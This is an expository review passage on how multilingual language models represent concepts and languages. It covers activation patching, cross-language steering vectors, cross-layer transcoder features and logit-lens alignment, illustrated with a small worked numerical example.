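In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activations between 200 pairs of translation prompts in the 32-layer Llama-2 7B. In each pair, one prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word such as "Buch" (book), and the other asked for the Chinese translation of a French word such as "citron" (lemon). Both prompts began with five solved examples. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the German-to-Italian prompt into the French-to-Chinese prompt, one layer at a time.

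Copying at layers 0 to 11 made little difference, and the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. With copying at layers 12 to about 16, the most probable answer was "limone", the Italian word for lemon. With copying at later layers, it was "libro", the Italian word for book.

Neither prompt asked for "limone". The model took the language from one and the concept from the other, so the two can vary independently. The result also shows that, at the last position, the output language is present from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B the "limone" phase was smaller, which suggests the two steps overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also cite parallel work on factual questions that found the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

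They then copied states at the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt, overwriting one layer and all the layers after it. If they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model translated the new word into Chinese. Next they averaged the states for one concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same pair of languages gave no such gain. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama-2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

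A simple model of the state explains this:

h = c + ℓ

where c depends only on the concept and ℓ only on the language. The average over five languages keeps c. If the five language parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is only 1/√5, or 45 per cent, as long as each of them. Errors peculiar to one language shrink in a similar way. If a German word is ambiguous, for instance, averaging over more German examples won't remove the ambiguity, but averaging in the Dutch and Spanish words may.

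The averaged states also work for answers longer than one word. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt for definitions, Llama-2 7B wrote definitions at least comparable to those it wrote for the word itself, judged by their similarity to dictionary entries.

These results are strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the concepts are language-agnostic, but a model that converted every input to English would pass the same tests. They did not test concepts peculiar to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Such words would help distinguish these two explanations, because English has no single word for the model to convert them to.

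### Steering with vectors from another language

If languages share a space, a steering vector computed in one language should work in another. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with sentiment in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024). They subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its hidden state for "Good" and added the difference to the model's hidden states while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English vector shifted sentiment about as well as one made from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency.

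The same method changed the models' answers in arithmetic. Given "4=1+", Llama-2 and Llama-3 normally continue with "3". Wu and colleagues added the difference between the states for "two" and "three", taken from sentences written in English words. At the best strength, the models correctly altered more than 90 per cent of 846 such sums, writing a different digit and then completing the sum to fit it, as in "4=1+2+1".

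Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They made vectors for 72 target words from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and added a second vector to steer the model toward the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. They take the clear advantage for English as evidence that the models choose such words in English.

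The English-pivot account doesn't predict this advantage. If a middle layer had turned the French "chien" into "dog", the French vector would be the same as the English one and work equally well. A difference between them means that the model has not fully converted the French vector at that layer. The result fits better with a shared space into which the model maps English words more accurately, perhaps because its training data contained more of them.

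The two studies measured different things, which may explain why only one found an advantage for English. A slightly wrong vector may still make a text more positive, because many different words can do that, but it is less likely to produce one particular noun. The studies also used different models.

Schut and colleagues also blended the states for the same fact in two languages, for example

α · h("hoofdstad van Canada") + (1 − α) · h("capital of Canada")

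where the Dutch phrase means the same as the English one. If each state is c + ℓ, the blend keeps the whole of c and mixes only the languages. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as this predicts. The models were also inclined to answer in English. That inclination concerns the language of the answer, and it doesn't require the fact itself to be stored in English.

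There is better evidence that the language part affects more than the choice of words. Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's states on English questions and on their translations, then added this difference to its states when it answered questions in the other language. This made smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models more accurate. Pushing the states away from English made the answers less accurate and less consistent across languages. The models answer these multiple-choice questions with a letter, so the gain can't come from writing in English. Later layers seem to work better on English-like states, which we wouldn't expect if the space were perfectly neutral. They may do so because they were trained mostly on such states, even if they never compute with English words.

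### Features that several languages share

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a shared space needs English. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of a few features, each of which responds to a pattern in the text. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later feed-forward layers.

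They trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. For each feature they calculated

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l / log 5

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature that responds only to German scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

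The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. So a shared middle region can form without English, but this doesn't rule out an English pivot in a model trained mostly on English. Harrasse and colleagues found that the overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English increased.

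Another weakness of the score is that it records where a feature is active but not what it means, so a feature for the beginning of a sentence could score 1 without representing any shared concept. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture, but their four-layer models did not show the pattern, so depth also seems to matter.

In the late layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features and switched on another's. This raised the rank of the answer in the new language, but getting it to first place usually took further changes. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, which is consistent with the model writing in the dominant language by default.

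Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar asymmetry. It uses largely the same features to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 are active on all three prompts, though only 10 are influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt makes the model give a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", or one language's features with another's, changes only that part of the answer. The antonym swap needed six times the features' normal activation, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

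Yet the shared features that promote the answer "large" have stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese word. To answer in other languages, the model relies more on additional features, each specific to one word in one language. This supports the view that the concept is neutral and English is the default output language.

### Can a state be shared and language-specific at once?

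Some measurements seem to contradict the idea of a shared space. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B reason about the same English questions in 15 languages. For each language, they averaged the model's hidden states over all reasoning tokens and questions. These averages were separate at every layer shown in the paper, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were.

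Wu and colleagues compared the representations of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. Translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

Both results follow if a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Suppose that the concept part has length 1, the language part has length 2, and all parts that differ are at right angles. The cosines are then:

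| Pair of sentences | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, different languages | 0.2 |
| Different meanings, different languages | 0 |
| Different meanings, same language | 0.8 |

Language accounts for most of each hidden state, but Wu and colleagues found that translations are still closer to each other than unrelated sentences in the two languages are. Xu and Zhang averaged over many questions, which removes most of what differs between meanings and leaves the language part. Dumas and colleagues instead averaged over languages, which removes most of the language part and keeps the meaning.

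The effect of model size can be explained similarly. In Lim and colleagues' logit-lens readings, larger models leaned more towards the language of the prompt, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, especially between English and Chinese. A larger model could both share more concepts across languages and represent more clearly which language it is working in. The logit-lens readings compare a native answer with its English translation, so they mainly reflect how the model represents the language, while the count of shared features reflects the shared concepts.

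### Neither account implies the output layer's geometry

Like fitted probes, most of these experiments would give the same results in any coordinates. If a layer held Bh instead of h, for an invertible matrix B that the later layers undo, a copied state would be multiplied by B too, and so would an average of k states:

(Bh_1 + … + Bh_k) / k = B (h_1 + … + h_k) / k

The patched model would give exactly the same answers, but the logit lens could return anything. The same is true of steering vectors made from hidden states. The evidence for shared concepts therefore doesn't support native alignment.

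BLOOM's languages share a space in its middle layers that the unembedding can't usefully decode. Wu and colleagues found that these layers represent translations similarly, but the tokens closest to those representations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

Inserting unembedding rows into middle layers does test alignment. In Python, `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` produce the same numbers, but the second form states the start explicitly. For 159 calls in the short form, Wu and colleagues added the row for "start" minus the row for "end" to Llama-2's layer-17 state at the opening parenthesis. At the best strength, 67 per cent of the calls changed to the long form. That form required the model to write "0", not "start", so later layers must have responded to the added vector as a concept instead of passing it on to the output.

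They ran a similar experiment on Chameleon, a model that processes images and text. In pictures containing two colours, they replaced the states for one colour, from a chosen layer onwards, with the row for a new colour minus the row for the old one. With the best starting layer, the model named the new colour and still identified the unchanged colour correctly in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases.

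This suggests that later layers can use some words' unembedding rows as directions for the concepts those words name. But those layers may respond to more than these rows. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, swapping words along their unembedding rows worked less often than swapping them along their Jacobian directions.

Wu and colleagues avoided unembedding rows in their multilingual experiment because the difference between the rows for "Good" and "Bad" may be nearly parallel to the difference between the rows for "Bueno" and "Malo". Adding the English difference could then promote the Spanish word directly, without any shared concept in the middle layers. If such differences are parallel across languages, finding one in a middle state can't show that the state is English.

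A small example shows how a state can be aligned for concepts but not for languages. The first coordinate separates flower from house, and the second separates English from Chinese. The third holds the instruction to answer in Chinese, which the unembedding ignores. The rows are

- flower = (2, 1, 0) and 花 = (2, −1, 0)
- house = (−2, 1, 0) and 房 = (−2, −1, 0)

Let the middle state be (1, 1, −1). With gains of 1, the normalization leaves it unchanged, and the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 87 per cent. Based on the instruction in the third coordinate, the last layer subtracts 2 from the second. The final state is (1, −1, −1), which gives 花 a probability of 87 per cent.

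The log-odds of "flower" against "house" are 4 in both the middle and final layers, as are the log-odds of 花 against 房, so the lens identifies the concept correctly. But the log-odds of "flower" against 花 are +2 in the middle layer and −2 in the final layer, even though the middle state already contains the instruction to answer in Chinese.

Llama-2 7B seems to behave like this. The patching results show that the state at the last position determines the output language from about layer 12, yet the logit lens favours English for many layers after that. The model is using information about the output language that the unembedding doesn't decode correctly in those layers.

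As with LLM-jp, the middle layers' default language depends on the training text. On 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia, Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3's middle layers, from layer 17 until layer 31, gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the token itself. Baichuan-2's middle layers instead decoded to Chinese, even when the text was English.

In the small example, both accounts fit the middle state. Its second coordinate could be part of the English word "flower", or a default that the model adds to every concept. Setting that coordinate to zero in the middle layer would distinguish them. The last layer would still produce 花 with 89 per cent probability, so this network can translate without the English component. The equivalent test in a real model would be to remove the average difference between English and Chinese rows from the middle states and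 check whether translation still works.

Native alignment requires correct log-odds as well as the right concept at the top of the list. One could check this by comparing the log-odds of "flower" against "house" with those of 花 against 房 at the same layer. If the two rose and fell together across many texts, that would be evidence that the middle layer represents a shared concept along directions the output layer also uses.
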